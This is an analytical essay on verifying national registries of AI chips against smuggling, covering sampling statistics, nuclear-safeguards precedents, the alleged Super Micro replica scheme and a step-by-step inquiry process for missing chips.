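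Several of these codes match events in the life of a chip. A shipment has one code and its receipt at another site has a different one, so both ends record the movement. Accidental loss and theft come under "other loss", which is separate from material that the plant has measured and thrown away. Some waste goes into storage because the plant cannot currently recover the material in it. This waste leaves the plant's inventory but stays on site and under safeguards. A failed chip that its owner keeps to protect sensitive data could be treated the same way. Inspectors would no longer expect to find it in a rack, but they could still ask to see it.

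When a plant renames a batch of material, it reports a decrease under the old name and a matching increase under the new one at the same time. Operators could likewise report a replaced chip by removing the old serial number and adding the new one in a single report, which would stop outdated entries from building up. Two batches in the same accounting area cannot share a name, and a similar check would reject duplicate serial numbers.

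A correction must identify the earlier entry it corrects. In a chip registry, this rule would prevent an operator from quietly overwriting a serial number after a draw. Inspectors could also count how often each operator makes corrections and for which chips. Plants must keep supporting documents, such as shipping papers, for each transaction. They must also keep a record of how they investigated the cause and size of any accidental loss.

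None of the nuclear categories covers an item that is away and due back by a certain date, so a chip registry would have to add that deadline itself.

### Evidence for each status, and who could forge it

If a chip is reported as in repair or replaced, the best evidence comes from the company that received it. Inspectors should ask Nvidia or the server maker directly, because an operator could edit a copy of a return form. They should ask whether the old chip arrived, not just whether a return case exists. A diverter could report a working chip as faulty, sell it and pay Nvidia's charge for the unreturned part, if it could get the claim past Nvidia's support engineers. The maker's records should link the replacement's serial number to the old one, and inspectors can find the new chip in its socket. This proves that a new chip came in, but not that the old one was returned.

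Employees of the chip maker or server builder could falsify these records. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case charged an executive and another senior employee, so inspectors cannot assume that a seller's records are independent of the smugglers. Inspectors should compare the server builder's records with Nvidia's where possible.

If the failed chip is still on site, the operator can show it to inspectors. But the operator could move the serial-number sticker from one chip to another, a trick that Avellar and Grunewald warn about for chips sent in by post. One dead chip could then stand in for a different diverted chip at every visit. The identifier burned into the silicon is much harder to change. According to nacicankaya, an attacker could corrupt the code by blowing more of the tiny fuses that store it, but could not write a chosen code without opening the package and rebuilding the circuit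 with an ion beam. A laboratory could look for traces of that work. If a fault prevents inspectors from reading the code, they can put a tamper-evident mark on the chip so that nobody can present it again under another number.

For chips in transit, Avellar and Grunewald would compare the export licence with the carrier's tracking data, the waybill and the warehouse's receiving report. They rate document checks as the least effective kind of location check because companies can forge papers or hide behind complicated ownership. Tracking data that inspectors get from the carrier is harder to fake than a waybill supplied by the operator. But it shows only that a box travelled, and the shipper could have filled the box with something else. A dishonest recipient could also falsely confirm that the right chips arrived. A chip should therefore stay listed as in transit until the chip itself has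 been checked at its destination.

Staff can usually switch on a spare, or a chip that has moved to another site, and have it prove its identity with its built-in key. An operator would need to extract the key to forge this proof. Over a network, the proof does not show where the chip is, because a chip in a forbidden country could answer through a relay. Measuring how quickly the chip responds to servers at known locations would help, and developers have already built a basic version of this check for the H100. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a suitable server network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. But an operator could add delay to hide a chip's location, or use fast private lines to make it seem closer to a server than it is. Someone who took control of the servers could also falsify the measurements. An inspector who sees the chip in person avoids all of these problems.

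Destruction is the hardest status to confirm because it removes the best evidence, the chip itself. A recycler's certificate is only as reliable as the recycler, who could sell the chips and certify that they were shredded. Inspectors should read the identifier before the chip is shredded, or receive the dead chip themselves. Owners who worry about data on the chip could have the chip destroyed in front of an inspector.

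Inspectors can check a reported sale against the buyer's own registry entry, much as shipments are matched to receipts in nuclear accounting. A front company could falsely confirm a sale, but the chip would then be on its list, and inspectors could ask to see it. This check would fail if the company disappeared before inspectors arrived, so they should visit new or unknown buyers early.

The last source of evidence is the company that made the silicon. Nacicankaya infers from industry practice that TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes Nvidia's AI chips, very probably keeps a list of the identifiers it has burned into them. The list could expose replicas and made-up numbers. It would not show where a chip is, and a registry based on board serial numbers would also need Nvidia's records of which silicon went onto which board. An insider with access to the database could delete entries to hide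 smuggled chips. Nacicankaya suggests that TSMC publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the list each time it adds a batch. The fingerprint would not reveal the identifiers, but any later change to the list would produce a different one. It would not detect changes made before the fingerprint was published.

### When "in repair" becomes the standard excuse

If a repair entry takes a chip out of the count, a diverter has a strong incentive to file a false one. Inspectors could respond in four ways, each of which has weaknesses when used alone.

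Inspectors can sample the list of absent chips as well as the fleet. If the list is short, false entries soon make up a large share of it, so diverted chips hidden there are easier to find. Suppose the honest operator lists all 500 of its absent chips and the evidence fails for one in ten. Inspectors check 20 random entries and raise an alarm if the evidence fails for six or more, which gives the honest operator about a 1 percent chance of a false alarm. If a diverter adds 1,000 false entries, 70 percent of the list fails and inspectors will almost certainly catch it. If it adds only 200, they would catch it 78 percent of the time. With the main sample of 370, this makes 390 checks, half as many as when every missing chip counts. The calculation assumes that false entries fail the check, so inspectors need evidence that the diverter does not control.

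A cap on the list limits how much a diverter can hide. If no more than 1 percent of an operator's chips could be on the list at once, the diverter in the example could still hide 500 chips, half the quantity of concern, by adding false entries to its 500 genuine ones. A cap can also penalise honest operators with a faulty batch of chips or a newly opened site, where failures are more common. Inspectors should therefore treat a list over the cap as a reason for an inquiry, not as proof of cheating.

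Comparing the list with known failure rates reveals only large excesses. If 1,000 of the 100,000 chips were in repair for an average of 30 days each, the operator would be sending about 12 percent of its chips for repair each year, compared with 0.45 percent on the Delta supercomputer. But published rates vary so much that a diverter could probably find one to match its explanation. A 2023 CNAS paper cites data from the Titan supercomputer that imply a failure rate of about 28 percent a year for an older Nvidia chip, roughly seven times the rate implied by the chip's specification. At 28 percent, a fleet of 100,000 chips would have about 2,300 in repair at any time. Inspectors would do better to compare an operator's repair rate with its own past rate and with the rates of other operators that use the same chip model.

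The most useful of the four measures is a deadline for return or destruction. With a deadline, a false repair entry hides a chip for only 30 days before inspectors can again count it as unexplained. To stop a diverter from renewing the false entry every month, the registry could refuse a second repair entry until the chip has passed an identity check since the first. The diverter's only remaining option would be to declare the chip beyond repair and destroyed, so the evidence for destruction should be at least as strict as the evidence for repair.

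Large operators could meet these requirements fairly easily because they already track repairs. A small reseller that keeps its records in a spreadsheet would find it harder. CNAS suggested exempting purchases of eight chips or fewer from inspection while that part of the market stays small, and the same exemption could apply to status entries.

### What US rules already require

Inspectors cannot use general export records to check an explanation for a missing chip, because the records count past deliveries and do not track where the chips are now or whether any are in repair.

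The closest American model is the Data Center Validated End User programme, which lets approved data-centre operators receive controlled chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The Federal Register (2024) notice that created the programme in October 2024 required operators to report to BIS twice a year and accept on-site reviews. The version of BIS's *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)* from that time required each report to include the current inventory, when items arrived and who received them.

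The version of the regulation in force in May 2026 still required the inventory and the arrival dates, but no longer the name of the recipient. Reports were due on 15 July and 15 January, about two weeks after each half-year ended, so just before a deadline the information in the latest report could be six and a half months old. The regulation did not require reports to include serial numbers or reasons for a chip's absence, although BIS could attach conditions to each approval. Operators also needed separate authorisation to transfer chips to anyone else, so a lawful sale should have left a record at BIS as well as with the buyer.

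BIS's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* set out a more detailed model. The Biden administration added them in January 2025 as part of its AI Diffusion Rule, a plan for worldwide limits on chip exports. Operators would have had to account for the chips at each facility twice a year, including those lost, damaged, failed, relocated or resold. They would also have had to keep a chain of custody during transport, check the inventory on arrival, report any theft, loss or tampering within 30 days, and use verifiable procedures for disposing of old chips. The government never enforced the diffusion rule, and in November 2026 BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the regulations that implemented it.

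The diffusion rule also gave some approved operators an incentive to make false reports. It limited how much computing power they could install in each country but did not count chips lost to failure, damage or resale, so an operator at its limit could have made room for a new chip by reporting a working one as broken. If a future registry is tied to quotas, officials should free up room only after the maker or an inspector has confirmed that the old chip is gone.

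## Can real diversion hide inside the tolerance?

It can, if the diverter takes few enough chips. The 790-chip sample with a tolerance of seven was designed to catch an operator who has diverted 1 percent of its stock. Suppose instead that a country has declared a million chips, 0.5 percent are missing for innocent reasons, and a diverter has taken another 0.3 percent, or 3,000 chips. They would be worth $120 million at the $40,000 per chip that CNAS used in its 2023 budget. A sample of 790 would contain about six missing chips on average, compared with four if nobody had diverted anything. The alarm goes off at eight or more, which would happen in only about 30 percent of checks.

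Factories don't face this difficulty in the same form, because defects aren't planned. Avenhaus and Krieger distinguish inspection from quality control for this reason, and assume that anyone who breaks the rules does so strategically. A diverter who knows the sample size and the tolerance can calculate the odds of being caught and choose how many chips to take accordingly.

### Four visits, one test

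If inspectors visit every three months and apply the same rule each time, the chance of catching the 3,000-chip diversion at least once in a year rises to about 76 percent. But the chance of at least one false alarm in a year at an honest operator also rises, to about 18 percent.

Adding the four samples together works better, because it gives the inspectors a single count from 3,160 chips. On average, about 16 of those chips would be missing for an honest operator and about 25 for the diverter. If 23 or more missing chips trigger an alarm, the false-alarm probability is about 5 percent for the whole year and the detection probability is about 70 percent.

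| Share of stock diverted | Alarm in one sample of 790 | Alarm in at least one of four samples | Alarm when the four samples are pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 18% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 11% | 36% | 20% |
| 0.2% | 19% | 58% | 45% |
| 0.3% | 30% | 76% | 70% |
| 0.5% | 53% | 95% | 95% |
| 1% | 91% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

The separate tests seem to do better in the middle rows only because they allow more false alarms. If inspectors accepted a 17 percent false-alarm probability for the pooled test, they could lower the threshold to 20 missing chips and catch the 0.3 percent diversion 88 percent of the time. If they instead raised the tolerance of the separate tests to nine, which would keep the false-alarm probability at about 3 percent a year, they would catch the same diversion only 37 percent of the time.

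Pooling results across visits does better because separate tests ignore how many chips were missing at each visit, as long as the number is within the tolerance. Under a tolerance of seven, a visit with seven missing chips counts the same as a visit with none. Four visits in a row with six or seven missing would be very unusual for an honest operator, yet each would pass.

The pooled test is weaker when the diverter acts late. If the 3,000 chips leave just before the fourth visit, the first three samples are normal and dilute the last one, so the pooled test raises an alarm only about 15 percent of the time. It would miss even a 1 percent diversion at that point about 40 percent of the time. Inspectors could therefore also raise an alarm whenever a single visit's sample has 11 or more missing chips. This high threshold would add at most about one percentage point to the yearly false-alarm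 probability and would catch a sudden 1 percent diversion 64 percent of the time.

### Tests that keep a running total

A year is an arbitrary period, and a diverter could straddle two of them. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a test that avoids fixed periods by keeping a running total of small excesses. After each visit the inspector calculates

S = max(0, previous S + x − k)

where x is the number of missing chips in the new sample and k is an allowance, set between the honest average and the average for a diverter. The total never falls below zero, so a long run of good visits does not build up credit that a diverter could spend later. An alarm follows when S reaches a fixed limit, h.

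In samples of 790 chips, the average number missing is about 4 with no diversion and about 6.3 with a 0.3 percent diversion, so 5 is a suitable allowance to subtract from each visit's count. Suppose the alarm is raised when the running total of these differences reaches 6, and four visits find 7, 6, 7 and 6 missing chips. Each visit would pass by itself, but the running total goes to 2, 3, 5 and then 6, so the fourth visit raises an alarm.

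With these settings, an honest operator has about a 3 percent chance of a false alarm in the first year and about 5 percent in later years. The running test catches the 0.3 percent diversion within a year 56 percent of the time and within two years 88 percent of the time. A pooled yearly test with the same 3 percent chance of a false alarm catches it in the first year 63 percent of the time, but inspectors have to wait until the year ends for the result. The running test takes about five visits on average to catch the diverter. Judging each visit's sample separately, with a tolerance of nine, takes about nine visits and gives slightly fewer false alarms.

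Nuclear accountants apply Page's test to the difference between the amount of material a plant should have and the amount it measures. In *Exercise 4*, a tutorial for Sandia National Laboratories' accounting software, the user simulates a plant that closes its accounts every 416 hours over an operating year of about 270 days. With no loss in the simulation, the user adjusts the threshold until about 5 percent of simulated years raise an alarm. The user then simulates an abrupt loss of uranium, which the same threshold detects in roughly 50 to 60 percent of years. Chip inspectors could set the threshold h in the same way, by simulating years of honest repairs, moves and late paperwork.

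All of these tests add up small excesses, which could come from diversion or from too low an estimate of q. The more data inspectors pool, the more accurate that estimate needs to be. If the honest absence rate is actually 0.6 percent instead of 0.5 percent, the false-alarm probability rises from 5 to 11 percent for a single 790-chip sample and from 5 to about 20 percent for the pooled test.

### When honest absences outnumber the diverted chips

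This weakness matters most for very large stocks. With ten million declared chips and q at 0.5 percent, 50,000 chips are missing for innocent reasons on an average day, five times the 10,000 that CNAS chose as its quantity of concern.

If no honest chip were ever missing, about 2,300 checks would detect a diversion of 10,000 chips with 90 percent probability. With 50,000 honest absences, inspectors have to distinguish a missing rate of 0.5 percent from one of 0.6 percent. Doing so with 5 percent false alarms takes about 46,500 checks, in which an honest stock would be missing about 233 chips and a diverted one about 279. That is twenty times as many checks, and more than the 30,000 a year that the CNAS programme could make at full capacity.

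Even this sample is large enough only if inspectors know q exactly. If they know only that q is between 0.5 and 0.6 percent, no sample is large enough. In a stock of ten million chips, 60,000 would be missing if the honest rate were 0.6 percent, or if it were 0.5 percent and 10,000 chips had been diverted. Inspectors could not tell these cases apart even by counting every chip.

Calibration could narrow the range, but a trial at trusted sites would have to check about 19,000 chips to estimate q to within ±0.1 percentage points, and about 120,000 to estimate it to within ±0.04. The result would apply only to operators like those in the trial.

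Inspectors can do much better by reducing q. If confirmed explanations cover nine in ten absences, only 5,000 of the ten million chips are missing without explanation. The sample needed to detect 10,000 diverted chips then falls to about 7,850. A 20% error in estimating the 5,000 would be 1,000 chips, a tenth of the number diverted. These gains depend on keeping false repair claims out of the registry.

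### The dispute over plutonium plants

Nuclear inspectors have argued about a version of this problem for decades. They aim to detect the loss of one significant quantity, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium, according to a table in the IAEA Bulletin, the agency's magazine. At a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel, the material is dissolved in acid and flows through tanks and pipes, so the operator can measure it but not count it.

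In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that the agency could not meet its own goal at large plants of this kind. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, went back over Miller's case fifteen years later. The example was Rokkasho, a Japanese plant designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Eight kilograms is about 0.1 percent of the plutonium that would pass through it annually, while measurement errors at such plants were about 1 percent. The agency calculated the smallest loss it could expect to detect as

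E = 3.29 × σ × A

where σ is the relative measurement uncertainty and A the amount of plutonium processed between two inventories. The 3.29 is twice 1.645. An alarm threshold 1.645 standard deviations above zero gives 5 percent false alarms, and the true loss must lie another 1.645 above that threshold for inspectors to detect it 95 percent of the time. With one inventory a year, E at Rokkasho came to 246 kilograms, more than 30 significant quantities.

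The formula also works for chips, with the uncertainty in q in place of the measurement error. If inspectors know q with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, then σ × A for a stock of ten million is 10,000 chips, and the smallest loss they can reliably detect is about 33,000. To reliably detect a loss of 10,000, they would need a standard error of about 0.03 percentage points.

Several parties answered Miller's argument in practice. The agency had for a time used a relaxed goal based on what its instruments could detect, but left it out of the criteria it issued in 1991. Lyman suspected that dropping it also hid how poor the figures were. In 2004 the agency's advisers judged its criteria basically sound and gave priority to "integrated safeguards", an approach that draws on wider information about a state and can relax some goals where the agency has found no sign of undeclared material.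 De Montmollin, Higinbotham and Gupta questioned the fixed quantity itself in *Fuel Cycle Based Safeguards*, pointing out that inspectors applied the same absolute goal to all similar plants regardless of the rest of the country's nuclear industry.

Operators resisted the measurements that would have settled individual cases. At a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, plutonium powder stuck to the equipment, and by 1994 the accounts were short by about 69 kilograms. The instrument that measured the residue was accurate only to about 15 percent, or roughly 10 kilograms, so the International Atomic Energy Agency could not rule out the loss of a bomb's worth. The agency asked the operator to cut open the sealed boxes and measure the powder directly. The operator refused until a campaign group made the shortfall public, then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment. In late 1996 it announced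 that the shortfall was below 10 kilograms.

Lyman drew the opposite conclusion to the operators. He argued that after the attacks of 11 September 2001 most people accepted occasional false alarms in exchange for airport security, and that nuclear inspectors should therefore aim for higher detection probabilities. The comparison leaves out how long a false alarm can take to resolve. A bag search takes a few minutes, while resolving the shortfall at Tokai took more than two years after it became public. The Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project at the University of Texas (NPPP 2016) reached a similar diagnosis to Lyman's and blamed industry opposition, national sovereignty and cost for the failure to adopt known improvements. It wanted countries to stop building plants that inspectors could not adequately check.

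Slow losses were the hardest to detect. In 2005 the operator of Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, discovered that a broken pipe had leaked about 190 kilograms of plutonium, in solution, inside the plant. The leak was next to one of the tanks where staff measured incoming material, yet it went unnoticed for about eight months, until the accounting department spotted a discrepancy. Confirming the leak took another month. Nobody had diverted anything, but a diverter who drained material at the same pace might have gone undetected for as long.

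Miller also calculated that weekly inventories could reveal an abrupt loss of 8 kilograms at a large plant, because less material, and so less error, would build up between counts. But this was impractical because each inventory took about a week. Chip inspectors can apply the same remedy more easily by dividing the stock by owner and site and testing each part separately. They can also count chips one at a time, which nobody can do with dissolved material. Their uncertainty comes mostly from records, which operators can improve without opening any equipment.

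### How many diverted chips matter?

The figure of 8 kilograms of plutonium is based on roughly what one nuclear explosive needs. AI chips have no such natural unit, and the proposed numbers differ widely.

The 10,000 chips in the CNAS plan could equip one competitor, since an AI laboratory in 2023 needed thousands or tens of thousands of chips to develop a frontier model. The paper's ideal limit of tens or hundreds of smuggled chips a year would keep the total well below what one laboratory needs.

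MIRI's draft treaty has a much lower number because it aims to stop secret training altogether. According to the notes on If Anyone Builds It, a website that accompanies a book by two MIRI researchers, owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a monitored facility. At realistic speeds, 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations, the level at which the draft prohibits training. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, so few hobbyists would exceed the limit by accident. According to the same notes, however, clusters below 100 chips may be quite difficult to find, and the limit might still have to fall to 8.

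The 16-chip figure limits what an owner may keep outside monitored sites. It is not a target for spot checks and could not serve as one. The next table shows how many of ten million registered chips inspectors would have to check to have a 90 percent chance of drawing at least one diverted chip, even if no honest chip were ever missing.

| Diverted chips | Basis | Chips to check |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | One large training cluster (CNAS) | 2,300 |
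| 100 | Ideal yearly limit on smuggling (CNAS) | 228,000 |
| 16 | Largest unmonitored cluster (MIRI's draft treaty) | 1.3 million |

Sampling can therefore police only the first of these goals. For the others, a treaty or an export agency would have to rely on intelligence, sales records, informants and checks that every chip performs automatically.

A quantity of concern written as a number of chips also goes out of date, because each new generation of chips is more powerful. Based on figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, one of Nvidia's newer B200 chips has about as much computing power as 2.5 H100s. A diverter would need only about 4,000 B200s to match 10,000 H100s.

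Someone could also divert chips gradually, taking 3,000 a year and reaching 10,000 in a little over three years. Inspectors who compare each year only with the year before would see a steady 0.3 percent loss and might come to treat it as normal.

Estimates of real smuggling are far above 10,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate that smugglers had sent chips equal to 660,000 H100s to China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling stays hidden. Epoch AI guesses that between 10 and 80 percent of it comes to light. Public allegations alone add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents.

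Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 is roughly 3 percent of the world's stock, which would make the stock about 22 million H100-equivalents. If the smuggled chips had all been on a registry, spot checks would have found a loss of that size easily, with little need for a careful threshold. With q at 0.5 percent, a sample of about 150 chips and a tolerance of two would detect a 3 percent diversion 90 percent of the time. The problem of diversion hiding within the tolerance arises with smaller thefts, and with what smugglers would do once a registry existed.

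### Where the missing chips are

Besides counting missing chips, inspectors learn who owned each sampled chip, where it was, which model it was and when it was delivered. Chips missing for innocent reasons are mostly spread across these categories in proportion to the stock, while diverted chips tend to come from a few places.

Suppose 100 owners hold 100,000 chips each, and inspectors make the 5,000 checks a year that CNAS proposed for a stock of ten million, or 50 per owner. One owner has diverted 10,000 chips. If inspectors look only at the total number of missing chips across all owners, they expect to find 25 without the diversion and 30 with it. With a threshold that keeps false alarms at 5 percent, they would detect the diversion about 26 percent of the time.

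The same 5,000 checks detect diversion much better when inspectors count missing chips separately for each owner. In its sample of 50, an honest owner is missing 0.25 chips on average, and the diverter is missing about five. If inspectors raise an alarm whenever an owner is missing four or more, they catch the diverter about 78 percent of the time, and the chance of even one false alarm among all the other owners is about 1 percent. A further sample from the flagged owner would make the case much stronger.

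Epoch AI cites Bloomberg's reporting that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted servers equivalent to about 86,000 at the company's sites. The gap of about 50,000 chips would be 0.5 percent of a stock of ten million, which equals the honest absence rate in the example, but it is 37 percent of Megaspeed's reported imports. If the figures are right and inspectors asked Megaspeed for ten chips, there would be a 93 percent chance that at least two were missing, which would almost never happen with an honest owner. The alleged diversion remains unproved, and chips in transit or in storage could account for part of the gap.

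A jump in an operator's own rate of missing chips is another sign of diversion. Suppose an operator was missing 16 of 3,160 sampled chips over the past year and is missing nine of 790 at the next visit. If the underlying rate had not changed, nine or more chips would be missing about 2 percent of the time. This comparison avoids much of the difficulty of estimating q, because the estimate comes from the operator's own history. It misses diversion that began before the first inspection, which a comparison with operators that have similar equipment can reveal. It also misses diversion that grows so gradually that each visit looks much like the last, which a running total with a fixed allowance can reveal.

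The model and age of missing chips can also help distinguish diversion from outdated records. Outdated registry entries pile up among older chips, which have had more time to break and be replaced. Smugglers want the newest chips. In 2025 the B200 was the most sought-after chip on the Chinese black market, according to reporting that Epoch AI quotes. A group of missing chips that are all recent, expensive and from the same delivery therefore deserves more attention than the same number of ageing A100s.

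Honest absences also cluster, for example when a batch is faulty or customs officers hold a shipment. Other evidence can often separate these cases from diversion. If a batch is faulty, other buyers should be returning chips from it too, and the maker will know.

Searching for patterns also creates false alarms. If inspectors test 20 different groupings, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, a stock with no diversion will fail at least one test about 64 percent of the time if the tests are independent. Inspectors should decide before the draw which groupings they will test, set a stricter threshold for each, and treat any other pattern they notice as a reason to ask questions.

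A government that controls the registry can avoid most of these tests. It could take 100 chips from each of the 100 owners, so that no owner would stand out. Under a treaty between states, inspectors who look for bunching will catch a careless diversion or one that a company carries out alone. To catch a well-organised state, they still need to check the full sample of about 46,500 or reduce the number of unexplained absences.

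### Chips that only seem to be there

A diverter who can put a convincing substitute in the empty socket doesn't need to hide inside the tolerance. Prosecutors say this happened in the Super Micro case. In March 2026, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced charges against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker (*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*).

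According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of the manufacturer's servers in 2024 and 2025 and posed as their final user. A logistics firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. At least $510 million worth went there between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

The buyer still had to show the servers to auditors and inspectors. Prosecutors allege that the group set out thousands of non-working replicas at the places where the buyer was supposedly storing the real ones. The group allegedly used some of these in a rented warehouse for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025, and later reused some for an inspection by the Commerce Department. Before that inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to peel off labels and serial-number stickers and attached them to the replicas and their boxes. Surveillance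 cameras recorded them doing this.

One of the three, Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls, smuggle goods from the United States and defraud the country, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reported that Sun's sentencing is due in September 2027, that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and that Chang has not appeared in court. The claims against Liaw and Chang remain allegations. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know of the scheme.

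Replicas make a diversion look smaller than it is. If an operator diverts 1 percent of its chips and fills 70 percent of the gaps with replicas that pass inspection, only 0.3 percent seem to be missing, and the 790-chip sample catches the diversion 30 percent of the time instead of 91 percent. If the operator fills every gap, including those not caused by diversion, inspectors will find nothing missing.

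A perfect result can be odd. If q is 0.5 percent, the chance that all 3,160 chips sampled in a year are present is less than one in a million. An unusually careful operator could have a much lower q, so a clean record doesn't justify an alarm, but it is a reason to spend part of the next visit testing whether the chips work.

Inspectors need to run such tests on only some of the chips. If every server in a warehouse is a dummy, switching on one or two will reveal it. If replicas make up 1 percent of the chips, testing about 230 gives a 90 percent chance of including at least one. Some real chips will fail the test too. If 0.2 percent are out of service at any time, as on the Delta supercomputer, a sample of 230 from an honest operator will include at least one dead chip about 37 percent of the time. To tell a dead chip from a replica, inspectors would then have to open the server and read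 the code in the silicon, which a replica made of an empty shell and a sticker does not have.

A site's physical capacity can also reveal diversion. Avellar and Grunewald note that inspectors without a list of serial numbers may still see that a site could not house the chips it is supposed to hold. In the Super Micro case, the indictment alleges that the buyer lacked the capacity to store or use the quantities it was ordering. Power supply, cooling and floor space are hard to fake for thousands of servers, and inspectors can compare them with the declared stock before sampling any serial numbers.

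## What should follow when a chip cannot be found?

Suppose five servers holding 40 chips have vanished from an operator's stock of 100,000 chips. A random sample of 790 chips has only about a 27 percent chance of including any of the missing ones, and if it includes one, it will usually include no others. At first the inspector sees only one missing chip, just as when a technician has sent a faulty chip for repair and forgotten to log it. The response therefore has to start the same way in both cases and become more demanding as evidence comes in.

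### A sequence of responses

The CNAS and IAPS proposals describe only parts of such a sequence. The table gives a fuller version, with illustrative time limits.

| Step | Trigger | Time limit | Who decides | What closes the case | What keeps it open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recheck the number and location | Staff cannot show a sampled chip | 48 hours | Lead inspector | The chip turns up and passes an identity check | No chip, or a chip with another number |
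| Ask for records | The recheck fails | 5 working days | Case officer | An outside party, such as the maker, confirms the explanation | No records, or only the operator's own |
| Produce the chip or its remains | The records leave doubt | 30 days | Case officer | The chip or its remains carry the right identifier | Nothing arrives, or a substitute does |
| Draw a larger sample at the site | An alarm, a substitute, or several chips missing from one delivery | 2 days, without notice | Head of inspections | The number missing is within the tolerance, and the operator has explained any missing group | Too many chips are missing, or the group is still unexplained |
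| Visit related sites | The larger sample leaves the case open | 30 days | Head of inspections, with a lawyer's approval | Inspectors find the chips or trace them to a lawful holder | The chips are still missing, or someone refuses access |
| Consult the other government | Site visits fail | 60 days | Director of the agency or treaty body | The government provides access or evidence that settles the matter | Refusal, silence or an answer that inspectors cannot check |
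| Make a formal finding | Consultations fail | 30 days | A panel that took no part in the inspections | A written verdict with reasons | New evidence |

The inquiry into a missing chip consists of rechecking, asking for records and setting a deadline. The larger sample and the steps after it concern the operator. If a single chip never turns up and nothing else is wrong, the case officer ends the inquiry by recording an unexplained absence, which counts towards the operator's total at later visits.

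Inspectors should draw the larger sample as soon as one of its triggers occurs, even if the deadline for producing a chip is still running. Otherwise, a diverter could have 30 days to bring chips back or buy replacements before anyone looked further. Inspectors should also copy the registry and the site's logs on the first day.

A chip that turns up within 48 hours was probably nearby, but by day 20 it has had time to cross a border and return. An operator who finds a chip that late should also have to show where it was.

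Someone other than the inspector who reported the chip missing should judge the operator's explanation. A Wyoming gun dealer lost a licence over a document that ATF inspectors allegedly overlooked, and might have kept the licence if someone else had reviewed the file first.

### One missing chip

Suppose chip A is one of the four or so chips missing from an honest operator's sample of 790. The inspector opens the server and finds chip B, whose number is not in the registry. Staff explain that A failed in March and B replaced it. The case officer asks the server maker, which confirms three days later that A arrived at its repair centre and that B was the replacement. The officer closes the inquiry and the operator corrects the registry. A still counts towards the tolerance for that visit because the operator had not logged the replacement before the draw.

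If the maker has no record of A but the staff remember putting it in a storeroom, they have 30 days to find it. If they find it, inspectors read the code in the silicon and close the case. If they don't, the operator may deserve a fine for poor records, but nobody should accuse it of diversion over one chip worth about $40,000. The inspectors should send A's number to Nvidia and the server makers, so that a later warranty claim or support request under that number reopens the case.

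Even honest operators would often have missing chips that are never explained. When ATF followed up on missing guns in 2012, about 14 percent remained unexplained. At that rate, about four in ten visits to an honest operator would leave at least one chip unexplained, and an operator visited four times a year would have about two such chips in that time. If inspectors treated each one as a violation, they would soon accuse most large operators.

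### Forty missing chips

Now suppose the sampled chip belongs to the batch of 40. The inspector finds an empty space where the whole server should be. The delivery list shows that the server arrived in May with four others, and staff cannot produce those either.

The sample still contains only one chip from the batch, so the count probably stays within the tolerance. The batch is 0.04 percent of the operator's stock, far fewer than the 500 chips that are missing for ordinary reasons. Inspectors who looked only at the count would miss the significance of the empty spaces, so several chips missing from one delivery should be enough to trigger a larger sample.

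How serious the loss is depends on the scheme's purpose. Forty chips are only 0.4% of the 10,000 that CNAS wanted to detect. But if they are H100s, they are two and a half times the largest cluster MIRI's draft treaty would allow outside a monitored site.

An innocent explanation is still likely. The servers may have gone back to a leasing company or moved to another of the operator's buildings. If the carrier confirms the shipment and the recipient can show the chips, one visit or video call can close all 40 cases.

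If the operator has only its own paperwork, inspectors need to learn whether the loss is confined to this delivery. Suppose the site has 2,000 registered chips. Inspectors would set aside the 40 already known to be missing and draw 266 of the other 1,960, with a tolerance of three. This sample would have about a 90 percent chance of revealing a second loss of 40 chips and less than a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. A good result would suggest that the loss is limited to one delivery, but inspectors would still have to find the 40 missing chips.

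They would then visit the address on the shipping papers. If it is an empty office, or the occupant refuses to let them in, the case goes to that country's government and finally to the panel.

The whole sequence could take a little over four months, and a determined smuggler could move faster. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that servers worth $510 million went to China in about three weeks. The agency should therefore be able to pause new deliveries to the operator once a larger sample has failed or a batch remains unexplained. A pause of a few weeks would cost an honest operator some money, but it would not be a finding of guilt. It should end automatically unless an official renews it and gives reasons.

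### How the proposals compare

CNAS would let officials act much faster, because one missed deadline could lead straight to a temporary denial order. The plan reserves the order for owners who may intend to buy more controlled chips, which includes almost every growing data centre. Under US export rules, BIS can issue such an order for up to 180 days, without first hearing from the company, to prevent an imminent violation. One late chip is weak evidence that a violation is imminent. The order would be more appropriate after a larger sample fails or a replica is discovered.

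The plan would also let officials investigate past owners, which would help if a seller still has a chip that the registry has already assigned to the buyer. CNAS recognises that an owner may not have physical access to its chips, for example when another firm runs the data centre. The owner would then have to arrange the shipment with that firm, so a fair deadline should give both companies time to respond.

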